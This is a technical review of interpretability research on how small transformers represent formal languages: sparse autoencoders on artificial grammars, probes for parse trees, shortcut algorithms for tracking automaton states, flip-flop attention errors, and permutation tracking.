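With this term, the English-like model yielded latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had the expected effects. Raising the adjective latents produced more nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar. Raising the verb latents made further verbs less likely. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words changed. The researchers see this as a sign that correlated properties are hard to separate, but the test may be partly responsible. They raised the latent at every position, so raising an adjective latent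 would have pushed the model towards nouns even directly after another noun, where the grammar forbids them.

The same autoencoders found no interpretable latents for Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues explain this by the form of the new term, which favours latents with an approximately linear effect on the output. The feed-forward layer is closer to linear than attention, so the term favours latents that act through that layer. An adjective, verb or adverb determines what can come next wherever it appears, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The next symbol in Dyck-2 or Expr also depends on earlier symbols, which the transformer has to gather through attention.

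They tested part of this explanation by raising an adjective latent and passing on only the change in the feed-forward layer's output. This reproduced the full effect almost exactly, while passing on only the change in the attention output had almost no effect. The experiment supports their account of the adjective latent, but the link to the failures on Dyck-2 and Expr is still an inference. Poor reconstruction could also have contributed to the failure on Dyck-2, but is unlikely to have done so on Expr, where ordinary top-k autoencoders worked almost perfectly.

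More recent methods look for useful features without requiring outputs to blend in this way. For example, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) starts with last-layer features trained to preserve the model's output, then works backwards, training each earlier layer's features to predict those of the next layer.

### What each autoencoder can find

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) traced part of the sensitivity to assumptions built into the encoder. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If three groups of activations lie in a row, no such latent can respond to the middle group alone, because the side containing that group also contains one of its neighbours. A top-k autoencoder can have more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents for every activation, even though some properties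 need more dimensions than others.

Both problems occurred in the English-like grammar. Hindupur and colleagues trained new two-layer transformers on it and found that the parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions, so top-k autoencoders needed a different k to reconstruct each well. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent responds to every word of one part of speech and nothing else. ReLU latents scored lower, and their best scores came at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech.

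The team then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, in which each latent has a reference point and responds to activations near it. The number of active latents can vary. Its best latents matched parts of speech with an F1 score of 1, but this doesn't show whether changing them would alter the transformer's output. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE may split one concept among overly specialised latents, and they don't claim it is the best autoencoder in general.

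All these autoencoders also process each position separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the standard training objective treats latents at different positions as independent and assumes that about the same number are needed at each position. But in pretrained language models, the preceding 500 tokens could predict up to 80% of the variation in an activation, and activations at later positions spanned more dimensions. Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new.

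Bracket languages also violate both assumptions, because the stack changes by only one bracket at each step and its size varies along the string. Splitting a bracket model's activations in this way might separate the brackets that were already open from the latest change to the stack.

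## Parse trees inside models trained on context-free grammars

One stack is enough for bracket strings because each closing bracket has only one possible partner. In many other context-free grammars, the same few symbols can come from different nonterminals, and a parser may need to read much further to find out which. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on such grammars and concluded that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing these strings.

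### The grammars and the models

Each of the five main grammars has seven levels. The root is at the top, the symbols of the string (1, 2 and 3) are at the bottom, and each of the five levels in between has three nonterminals of its own. A rule replaces a nonterminal with two or three symbols from the next level down. In the hardest grammar, every nonterminal has three or four equally likely rules. Its strings have a median length of 247 symbols, and 5% are longer than 364.

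In one of the grammars, a 9 can become `33`, an 8 can become `12` or `331`, and a 7 can become `221`. The symbols `3312` may therefore be a complete 9 followed by a complete 8, or a complete 8 followed by the start of a 7. The rest of the string nearly always determines which reading is correct, so a whole string has only one likely parse tree even though many short stretches have several.

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of nonterminals small to preserve this ambiguity. When a grammar has many nonterminals, neighbouring symbols often reveal their parent. For this reason, an English grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, is much easier. Its sentences average 28 symbols, and a transformer with only 135,000 parameters generated valid ones about 95% of the time.

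For the hard grammars, Allen-Zhu and Li used the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. The bracket models in the earlier experiments had one to four layers. Each GPT-2 model learned to predict the next symbol by training on 4.9 billion freshly generated symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much the internal solution varies between random seeds.

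The researchers tested generation by sampling more than 20,000 strings per model, starting from either an empty prompt or the first 50 symbols of a valid string, and checking each with a conventional parser. The models usually generated grammatical strings, but the original GPT-2 design, which gives each position its own vector, did not learn the two hardest grammars well. Versions that encode the distance between positions did better.

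Memorisation can't explain these results. Among 20,000 samples, the sequences of nonterminals partway down the tree repeated so rarely that the models must be able to produce at least about 400 million different sequences, more than they have parameters.

### Filling a parsing table by hand

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. In parsing, each stored answer $T(i, j, A)$ records whether nonterminal A can produce the symbols from position i to position j. For a rule that turns A into B and C, the answer is yes if some cut point m divides the stretch correctly:

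$$T(i, m, B) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(m+1, j, C) = 1.$$

A rule with three symbols on its right-hand side needs two cut points. The parser processes the shortest stretches first and uses the results for longer ones.

For example, the table shows which substrings of `aaaaa` the symbol S can produce in a grammar with two rules, S → `a` S `a` and S → `a`.

| Start | End 1 | End 2 | End 3 | End 4 | End 5 |
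|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | **yes** |
| 2 | | yes | no | **yes** | no |
| 3 | | | **yes** | no | yes |
| 4 | | | | yes | no |
| 5 | | | | | yes |

The second rule makes every single symbol an S. No stretch of two symbols can be an S, because the first rule produces at least three. The stretch from 1 to 3 is an S because its outer symbols are both `a` and the table already has an S at position 2. By the same reasoning, the stretches from 2 to 4 and 3 to 5 are also S. A stretch of four would need an S of length two inside it, and there is none. The stretch from 1 to 5 has an `a` at each end and an S from 2 to 4, so the string is valid.

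Tracing back from the last entry gives the parse tree, which consists of the three entries in bold. The other six yes entries are correct for their own stretches, but no parse of the whole string uses them. A parser reading from left to right can't tell in advance which entries the tree will use. After three symbols, the stretch from 1 to 3 is a complete valid string, and only a fourth symbol shows that it isn't the whole string.

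With several nonterminals, the parser keeps a table like this for each one. The work grows with the cube of the string's length.

### Reading nonterminals from the last layer

Allen-Zhu and Li first asked whether the models' activations encode the parse tree, specifically which nonterminal covers each position at each level and whether that nonterminal's span ends there. For example, if nonterminal 12 expands to nonterminals 9 and 8, and these expand to the terminals `33` and `12`, the resulting string is `3312`. At its second position, nonterminal 9 ends one level up. At its fourth position, nonterminal 8 ends one level up and nonterminal 12 ends two levels up.

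The probe for position i combines the last layer's vectors $h_k$ from all positions:

$$G_i = \sum_{r=1}^{16} \sum_k w_{r,\,i \to k}\; f_r(h_k).$$

Each $f_r$ is a linear map, and the weights w depend only on the positions i and k. The probe can therefore weight positions differently, but the weights are the same for every string, so it remains linear in the activations. It can also use later positions, which are needed because the first symbols of a stretch often aren't enough to identify the nonterminal that produced it.

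The table gives results for the hardest grammar. The second column is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of the next symbol, and the remaining columns give the probe's accuracy at three levels.

| Model | Divergence | Just above the string | Middle level | Just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.0046 | 100% | 94.3% | 85.9% |
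| Relative positions | 0.0004 | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Rotary positions | 0.0006 | 100% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Attention set by distance alone | 0.0009 | 100% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Fixed uniform attention | 0.0011 | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa (fills in masked symbols) | – | 100% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | – | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

The untrained network is an important control because its activations still contain the symbols and positions in scrambled form, and the probe has many parameters. At the middle level, training raised accuracy from 45% to about 95%, so the probe alone can't explain the result. The difference is smaller just below the root, where the probe already reaches 69% on the untrained network and only nine points more on DeBERTa, a trained encoder.

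The scores for where nonterminals end are harder to interpret. Just below the root, the probe was 99.8% accurate for the model with relative positions, but also 99.4% accurate for the untrained model. A string of 250 symbols has only two or three such ends, so always answering "no" would be about 99% accurate. The lower levels are more informative. At the second-lowest level of nonterminals, the probe was 98.8% accurate for the trained model and 85.6% accurate for the untrained one.

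A second probe read only the vector at each position, or that vector and its two neighbours. In the models that predict the next symbol, this was enough to identify a nonterminal accurately at the position where it ends, but in the encoder it was not enough for the higher levels. This matters for the comparison with a parsing table because the next-symbol models hold the result for a stretch near its last symbol, where later positions could look it up.

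These probes make sense only when each symbol has one correct set of nonterminals. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated them successfully on less regular grammars, which had branches of different lengths and were selected for having unique parses. They also trained models on grammars whose strings have several parse trees. Those models generated valid strings well, but Allen-Zhu and Li could not apply the probes there.

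Higher levels of the parse tree became readable only in later layers and later in training. After 2,500 training steps, the probe on the model with relative positions was 96% accurate one level above the lowest nonterminals but only 71% accurate just below the root, where it later reached 93%. *Unraveling Syntax*, a study of transformers trained on artificial grammars, reports that small models tend to learn the smaller grammars within a larger one in parallel, rather than mastering the simpler ones first. The results may be compatible, since *Unraveling Syntax* measured prediction errors, not how well a probe could read nonterminals, and all levels in Allen-Zhu and Li's models improved together for much of training.

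### Attention between neighbouring ends

A constituent is the stretch of symbols that a nonterminal produces. If the model combines smaller constituents into larger ones, it has to move information between positions. In `3312`, nonterminal 9 ends at position 2 and nonterminal 8 ends at position 4. To find out at position 4 that the two form a 12, the model has to read from position 2. A model that works this way should therefore attend from the end of one constituent to the end of the constituent just before it.

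Generation requires a second table, which records the symbols that may come next. If a 12 may start at position 1 and a 9 covers positions 1 and 2, then an 8 may start at position 3. Here too, a position needs information from a nearby end, but that end may belong to a different level.

Attention weights depend strongly on distance, so nearby ends would receive extra weight even if the model ignored the grammar. To remove this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated each head's average attention at every distance and subtracted it:

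$$B_{j \to i} = A_{j \to i} - \overline{A}_{j-i}.$$

The remaining attention was concentrated on positions where a constituent ends and fell off quickly one symbol to either side. It was strongest between two such positions, especially adjacent ones. Different layers and heads specialised in different levels of the tree.

These averages over many strings and pairs of positions show a consistent preference, but not whether a head reads the necessary end each time two constituents combine, or what it copies when it does.

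The two models with fixed attention make the preference harder to interpret. In one, attention depends only on distance. In the other, eight heads in each layer spread their attention evenly over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols. Neither can give a symbol more attention for ending a constituent. Yet nonterminals were as easy to read from these models as from the one with relative positions, and both matched the true probabilities better than the original GPT-2 design.

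Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the models with relative or rotary positions did even better, and infer that attention by position alone is not enough to learn the grammars fully. This is a reasonable inference, since the divergences were roughly half as large or less with relative positions. But most of what the probes detect evidently doesn't require attention to adjacent ends. Such attention may help with the last part of the improvement, or it may only reflect information that the model has already computed by other means. The comparison isn't exact, because the uniform model is somewhat wider than the others, with 1,024 numbers per position instead of 768.

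A network with fixed attention could still use dynamic programming. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed such a network for grammars without recursion in which all rules for a given nonterminal have the same length. Its feed-forward layers work out which rule applies. The number of layers grows in proportion to the grammar's depth, and the number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, one nonterminal can have rules of two different lengths. If every nonterminal did, a tree as tall as theirs could take about $10^{88}$ shapes, so their fixed-attention models can't have learned this construction.

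### How much of the procedure the evidence covers

The probes show that the last layer contains the entries on the correct parse tree. In the table for `aaaaa`, these are the three entries in bold. Allen-Zhu and Li call these entries the backbone and argue that a parser needs no others, because they are enough to certify that a string is valid.

They are sufficient once the parser has determined the tree. Before that, stretches such as `3312` can fit the rules in more than one way, and a parsing table records all the possibilities. The probes didn't test for the ones that are later rejected, so a model that kept only the most likely analysis and revised it as more symbols arrived could pass the same tests. Training probes on prefixes with two possible analyses would help distinguish these procedures by testing whether the model represents both analyses with suitable weights.

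The evidence for the rule that combines entries is weaker, because it consists of average attention patterns. There were no interventions, so, as with depth in the bracket models, a probe may decode a nonterminal that the model doesn't use in its prediction.

Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that they can't determine the function of each neuron. They also consider it nearly impossible to identify which version of dynamic programming a model uses, since a programmer could fill the table in exponentially many orders and leave out different entries. That is a fair reason not to expect one specific program, but it makes the claim that models use dynamic programming hard to refute, because almost any network that stores constituents and combines them would qualify.

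### The inside-outside algorithm

A table of yes and no answers is enough to determine which strings are valid, but a language model has to assign probabilities. The inside-outside algorithm replaces each answer with two probabilities. The inside probability is the probability that the entry's nonterminal produces its stretch of the string. The outside probability is the probability that the grammar produces everything around that stretch, with the nonterminal filling the gap.

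Suppose the rule S → `a` S `a` has probability 0.4 and S → `a` has probability 0.6. The inside probability of S is 0.6 at position 3, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the stretch from 2 to 4, and 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096 for the whole string. The stretch from 1 to 3 also has an inside probability of 0.24, but its outside probability is zero because the grammar can't add two symbols on the right without adding two on the left. The stretch from 2 to 4 has an outside probability of 0.4. The product of its inside and outside probabilities is 0.096, the probability of the whole string, so this S is certain to be in the tree. The outside step separates the bold entries from the rest.

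Zhao et al. (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, connected this algorithm to the training of encoders such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words. They proved that it gives the best possible prediction when a probabilistic context-free grammar generates the text. If the word at position i is hidden, the probability of each candidate w is

$$P(w \mid \text{other words}) = \sum_A P(A \to w)\,\frac{\beta(A, i)}{\sum_B \beta(B, i)},$$

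where β is the outside probability of a nonterminal at that position. For instance, let the outside probabilities be 0.03 for a noun and 0.01 for a verb, with all other categories ruled out. The hidden word is then a noun with probability 75%. If "walk" makes up 2% of nouns and 10% of verbs, its probability is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 4%. When several words are hidden, the proof treats the mask as an extra word that every category can produce, and the same algorithm applies.

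According to Nandakumar and colleagues, Zhao et al. also showed that a transformer can implement the inside-outside algorithm, and used linear probes to recover nonterminals from transformers trained on artificial context-free grammars. The theorem gives a reason to look for this algorithm in such models, since training rewards near-optimal predictions, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is the only way to compute them.

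DeBERTa was trained to predict masked symbols, a task for which the inside-outside algorithm is optimal, but its activations contained relatively little information about the nonterminals near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that an encoder can usually work out a masked symbol by matching patterns in perhaps 20 symbols around it. This local shortcut may be only slightly less accurate than a full parse, and training may not remove that difference. The higher levels of the tree are more useful to a model that continues a string to its end, because it has to complete every constituent it has begun.

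### From probes to a circuit

Nandakumar and colleagues accept the probing results of both studies as evidence that trained transformers encode nonterminals. They say a theoretical explanation of why the architecture can represent such structure is missing, and offer their construction as one. A circuit analysis would instead explain how a particular trained model computes a nonterminal and then uses it, which Allen-Zhu and Li's probes and attention averages don't do. Research on syntax in language models also relies on probes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of that research, found that probing and behavioural tests were the most frequent methods even among the 140 mechanistic papers it covered.

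Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest a starting point for a circuit analysis. A researcher could take two prefixes that differ only in which nonterminal ends at a given position, and copy the vector at that position from one run into the other. If later layers use the stored nonterminal, the model should start to prefer continuations that are legal after the new one, and the nonterminal that the probe decodes one level up should change to match. Blocking attention to that position should remove the effect. In the models with fixed attention, the same experiment would show whether the nonterminals also affect the prediction, and by which route.

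## How transformers follow the state of an automaton

A finite automaton reading 100 symbols updates its state 100 times, each time starting from the previous state. A transformer processes all 100 symbols at once and may have only six or twelve layers. Transformers of this size can still give the right state at every position of much longer strings than they could handle by stepping through the automaton one symbol at a time. With one update per layer, a twelve-layer network could follow the state for only about a dozen symbols.

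### Combining symbols in pairs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed how a network can follow an automaton's state without processing the symbols one at a time. Each symbol defines a function from the automaton's current state to its next state. In the PARITY automaton, a 1 swaps "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. Applying two of these functions in sequence is equivalent to applying a single third function, so a network can compute the combined effect of two neighbouring symbols without knowing what state the automaton will be in when it reaches them.

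Permutations of three objects are a convenient example because each symbol rearranges the objects. The digits in a symbol list the objects' current places in their new order, so `213` swaps the first two objects and turns ABC into BAC. If the input is `213`, `132`, `231`, `321`, applying the symbols one at a time to ABC gives BAC, BCA, CAB and BAC.

A tree needs only two rounds. In the first round, `213` followed by `132` turns ABC into BCA, so this pair amounts to `231`. `231` followed by `321` turns ABC into ACB, so the other pair amounts to `132`. In the second round, `231` followed by `132` turns ABC into BAC, so the whole sequence amounts to `213`, the same result as before.

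A transformer that must output the state after every symbol can run one such tree per position, and the trees share most of their computation.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | `213` | `132` | `231` | `321` |
| After layer 1 | `213` | `231` | `321` | `132` |
| After layer 2 | `213` | `231` | `312` | `213` |

In the first layer, each position combines its own action with the action one place back. In the second, it combines its result with the result from two places back. After layer *l*, every position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ actions, or of all actions so far if there are fewer. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, because $2^7 = 128$.

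Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The width of the residual stream is proportional to the number of states, and the width of the feed-forward layers is proportional to its square. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the string's length. A shallow network could also memorise the answer for every string, but it would have to be enormously wide, so they look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the string's length.

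### When the number of layers can stay fixed

Some automata need even less depth. One layer is enough for PARITY because uniform attention adds up the 1s and the feed-forward layer computes whether the total is odd.

The same trick gives part of the answer for permutations. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps of two objects to produce it, and even otherwise. In the example, `213`, `132` and `321` take one swap each, and `231` takes two. Three of the four actions are odd, so the result must be odd, as `213` is. Counting the odd actions doesn't give the full answer, because three of the six arrangements (BAC, ACB and CBA) are odd.

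With three objects, a network can also find the rest by counting. Every permutation is a rotation, such as ABC to BCA, possibly combined with one fixed swap. Moving a rotation past a swap reverses the rotation's direction. A network can therefore find the parity of the swaps at each position, use it to give each rotation a plus or minus sign, and add up the signed rotations modulo 3. This takes a fixed number of layers however long the sequence is.

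To find out which automata allow this, Liu and colleagues used the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks any finite automaton into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks into primes. If the only parts are counters that wrap around and one-bit memories, the automaton is called solvable, and the number of layers the transformer needs depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string. This result has limited practical use because the width can grow exponentially with the number of states or faster, and the theorem gives no procedure for finding the parts.

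Much smaller networks can follow some automata. One example is an automaton that moves left and right along a row of squares with a wall at each end. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong position, because a move into a wall has no effect. Instead, the network can find the last time the automaton was at a wall and add up the moves since then, none of which was blocked. Two layers are enough for this, whatever the number of squares.

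Permutations of five objects have no such shortcut unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their Krohn–Rhodes parts include the group of 60 even permutations, which can't be broken down into counters and memories. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this case matters because a text that lists swaps of five balls and then asks where ball 5 ended up poses exactly this problem. Program code and lists of chess moves can pose it too. In their experiments, transformers with a fixed number of layers didn't learn to compose permutations, whereas a recurrent network needed only one layer.

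### What training found

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata, including permutations of five objects. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings, and the more complex automata needed more layers. Sixteen layers are more than enough for a tree over 100 symbols, so these results are compatible with the limit on five objects, which applies to a fixed network on strings of unlimited length.

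The accuracy doesn't show which shortcut a network learned. For the row of squares, the team found attention heads that resembled their construction. One head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, as a head that adds up moves would, and heads in the fourth layer attended to the most recent visit to the left or right wall. The team did not test these heads with interventions or claim that the networks follow the proofs, and they say they could interpret only a few simple models.

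The evidence for PARITY was of a different kind. A network that counts 1s and then looks up whether the total is odd should fail on totals that were rare in training. Of all bit strings of length 100, fewer than one in a thousand have more than 65 ones. The networks became less accurate as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from one half, and a further test linked the errors to the number of 1s. The networks also failed on longer strings. The automaton has only two states, so a network that stepped through it should handle 80 ones as well as 50. Counting is therefore a plausible explanation, although nobody located the count inside the network.

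Recurrent networks had neither problem. Transformers also avoided both when the researchers trained them to write down each state before computing the next and biased their attention towards recent symbols. These transformers follow the automaton step by step, so they lose the shortcut's speed.

### A one-bit memory with occasional errors

The one-bit memory among the Krohn–Rhodes parts is called a flip-flop. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied it on its own in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). Their strings consist of instructions, each followed by a bit. `w` writes the bit to memory, `i` ignores it, and after `r` the bit must be the one most recently written. So `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0` is valid, but `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` is not, because the last bit written was 1.

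A transformer with two layers and one head per layer can solve this. The first layer marks the bits that follow a `w`, and the second attends to the latest marked bit. The researchers' standard model was larger, with six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. They trained it on strings of 512 symbols, in which about 80% of the instructions were `i`. They scored only its predictions of the bits after `r`, on ordinary strings and on two kinds that are rare in training.

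| Test strings | Share of `i` | Writes per string, on average | Bits scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

Apart from a few runs in which training had not settled, the transformers made no errors on the ordinary strings. On the sparse and dense ones they made scattered errors, which the researchers call attention glitches. The number of errors varied widely between random seeds and even between stages of the same training run. A recurrent network with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth of the data, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

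The team trained more than 10,000 transformers in search of a remedy. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data helped most, but only 6 of 25 such runs were free of errors. A penalty on spread-out attention reduced errors about tenfold. More training on ordinary strings reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones.

More recent theory suggests that transformers have trouble generalising to longer strings on the flip-flop. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out which regular languages belong to C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Earlier work had found that transformers tend to generalise to longer strings on the languages that C-RASP can express and to fail on others. Brackets of one type with bounded depth are in this class, since a counter can track how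 many are open. The flip-flop isn't, because counting the writes does not reveal which bit was written last.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares the flip-flop to a program variable that later lines can overwrite. The leading commercial models it tested handled such variables well, but as sequences got longer, they did much worse on variables that depend on their own previous value or swap values with one another. Transformers trained on the tasks failed to generalise even for variables that can be written only once, which C-RASP can express. The test sequences had up to 64,000 changes of state and were far longer than those in most such experiments, so this failure may reflect a practical limit that the theory leaves out.

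### What attention explained about the errors

Liu and colleagues considered two reasons why a head might miss the latest write. One is that softmax attention gets diluted. If all attention scores lie between −σ and σ, the weight on a single position in a string of length *T* is at most

$$\frac{e^{\sigma}}{e^{\sigma} + (T-1)\,e^{-\sigma}}.$$

For σ = 3, that is about 80% at 100 symbols and 44% at 512. The loss may be harmless if the value vectors of ignored symbols contribute nothing, because layer normalisation can restore the strength of the remaining signal. Dilution is therefore a better explanation for dense strings, where many older writes compete with the latest one.

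The other reason is that attention scores can depend on position. Suppose a one-layer, one-head network represents position by a single number that grows along the string, as in Yao and colleagues' bracket models. The attention score from position *i* to position *j* then contains a term proportional to *i* × *j*. If its coefficient is positive, nearby symbols eventually outscore a distant write, even when they carry no information. If it is negative, an early write eventually outscores the latest one. The network can behave correctly at every length only if the coefficient is exactly zero, and ordinary training on only short strings does little to push it there.

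Trained networks were examined on a simplified task with three symbols: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. The network had to output the stored bit at every position, which one head can do by attending to the latest write. Networks with one layer and one head learned this pattern clearly when training penalised spread-out attention. Without the penalty, their answers were also correct, but their attention was more spread out.

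In some networks trained without the penalty, the largest attention weight was on the wrong symbol even though the answer was right. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector ranked the right symbol first. A large weight may only compensate for a short value vector, as in Wen and colleagues' analysis of bracket models.

Sharper attention made some errors easier to understand. In one case, the head attended strongly to an early write instead of the latest one. In another, a network trained on strings of 500 symbols was given a string of 834 symbols containing only two writes. Its attention was correct near the start but later drifted to recent symbols that did nothing. The researchers suggest the position term may have caused this drift. They tentatively attribute the fixation on an early write to the causal mask, which lets more positions attend to early symbols than to late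 ones, so training may overemphasise the early ones.

Attention patterns were less informative in larger networks. In a six-layer, eight-head network trained with the penalty, one head matched the ideal pattern, but other heads and layers could carry the same information. An attention weight of almost zero rules out any influence from a position if the network has a single head, but in a network with 48 heads, that position could still have an influence through another head. The attention patterns therefore explain individual mistakes in very small networks, but not the scattered errors of the 19-million-parameter models.

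### Four ways to track a permutation

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used more than one method to examine larger networks. They trained transformers to read sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and output the resulting arrangement after each permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a language model already trained on text. Others used GPT-2 models or started from random weights.

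The researchers listed four algorithms that a transformer might use and worked out what each would look like under probing and activation patching.

- The sequential algorithm adds one action per layer.
- The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, for example by the counting method for three objects.
- The associative algorithm composes neighbouring stretches in a tree.
- The parity-associative algorithm finds the parity in a few early layers by counting odd actions, then uses a tree to work out which of the arrangements with that parity is correct.

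The patching test ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first action. It then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, at one layer and for every position up to a chosen point, to find how long this prefix had to be to restore the original answer.

Suppose the network composes eight actions in a tree. Before the first layer, only position 1 holds the action that changed, so copying position 1 is enough. After the first layer, position 2 holds the product of the first two actions, and the rest of the tree uses that product, so the copied prefix has to reach position 2. The required prefix doubles with each further layer, reaching position 4 after the second and position 8, where the network gives its final answer, after the third.

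| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | grows by one position per layer | improves steadily | improves steadily or stays flat |
| Parallel | whole sequence after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | doubles with each layer | share of solved positions doubles | improves with the arrangement or stays flat |
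| Parity-associative | doubles, but parity needs the whole sequence early on | share of solved positions doubles | perfect after a few layers |

The prediction in the last row depends on whether the two sequences lead to results with the same parity, because the final position already holds the parity after a few layers. If the parities match, copying a prefix has to restore only the rest of the answer, and the test gives the same pattern as for the associative algorithm. If they differ, copying a prefix that is long enough for the tree but does not include the final position should produce an answer with the wrong parity.

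### Results for three and five objects

Li and colleagues found that some networks matched the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one, both for three objects and for five. Two training runs could differ in this way even when only the order of the data changed. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or the parallel one, even though the parallel one would have worked at any length for three objects.

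The two tests always agreed on which algorithm a network matched. A linear probe could read the parity from early layers in the parity-associative networks, but only from the last layer or not at all in the associative ones. When the two sequences in the patching test had different parities, copying a prefix at the middle layers of a parity-associative network gave answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

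Attention patterns also differed. The early layers of parity-associative networks contained heads that attended mostly to odd actions, which a network must do to count them. A head's score was how often, across sequences of different lengths, it gave odd actions significantly more attention than even ones. The highest average score in parity-associative networks was 90% for three objects and 84% for five, while no head in the associative networks averaged above 6%. The strong attention links in associative networks instead formed a rough tree, with several trees apparently overlaid.

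For three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism in the later layers of the parity-associative networks, with the three even arrangements on one face and the three odd ones on the opposite face. Each even arrangement was paired with an odd one, but the pairs varied between networks. The geometry was less tidy for five objects, which have 120 arrangements. In the network examined, parity again had its own direction, but the only other visible structure was four clusters that depended on the position of the first object, so much of the second stage remains unexplained.

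Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence of an algorithm. A network that composes stretches of doubling length will show the associative pattern regardless of how it stores and multiplies them. The description of the parity-associative algorithm is especially loose because it doesn't specify how the network composes what is left after parity. The researchers suspect that this step relies on memorisation or rules of thumb. The results are therefore better evidence of the order in which the network combines information than of the operation it performs at each step.

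### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Associative and parity-associative networks were both accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the associative ones usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative networks, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong, while in associative networks both failed at the same length.

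Li and colleagues could tell the two kinds of network apart early in training. Networks that ended up using the parity-associative algorithm first learned the parity for whole sequences, then the arrangements. The others improved on both together, and tended to learn faster and reach a lower final error.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture and initial weights, but little on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

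The researchers could also influence which algorithm a network learned. Networks trained to predict parity before the full task learned the parity-associative algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative one. Networks that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where some permutations tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Learning to predict random permutations first had no effect, so extra training alone can't explain the change. However, the experiments don't identify which property of the artificial documents, or of ordinary text, discourages counting.

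### Multiplying two group elements

It can be hard to identify how a network combines even two operations, as a dispute about a smaller task shows. Permutations of a fixed number of objects form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. In the smaller task, a network receives only two elements of a group, *a* and *b*, and has to output their product. This takes a single multiplication, so the network doesn't need a tree.

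Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), explained it by group representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). Parity is the simplest example for permutations, with +1 for even and −1 for odd. Another represents the permutations of three objects as rotations and reflections of a triangle. On this account, the network computes ρ(*ab*) and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

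$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Stander and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks use cosets instead. A coset is a class of group elements that share a certain property. For instance, `213` and `312` both move A to second place when they act on ABC. If *a* is in this class and *b* is in the class that moves whatever is in second place to third, their product must put A in third place. A network can combine several such clues until only one answer remains.

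The two accounts are difficult to separate because weights that encode cosets of this kind look like weights that encode representations. One can write a permutation as a matrix of zeros and ones that records which object goes where, and each entry indicates whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. Apart from a constant, this matrix contains exactly the same information as the standard representation. If a network's weights encode these cosets, the standard representation will therefore account for the weights almost perfectly.

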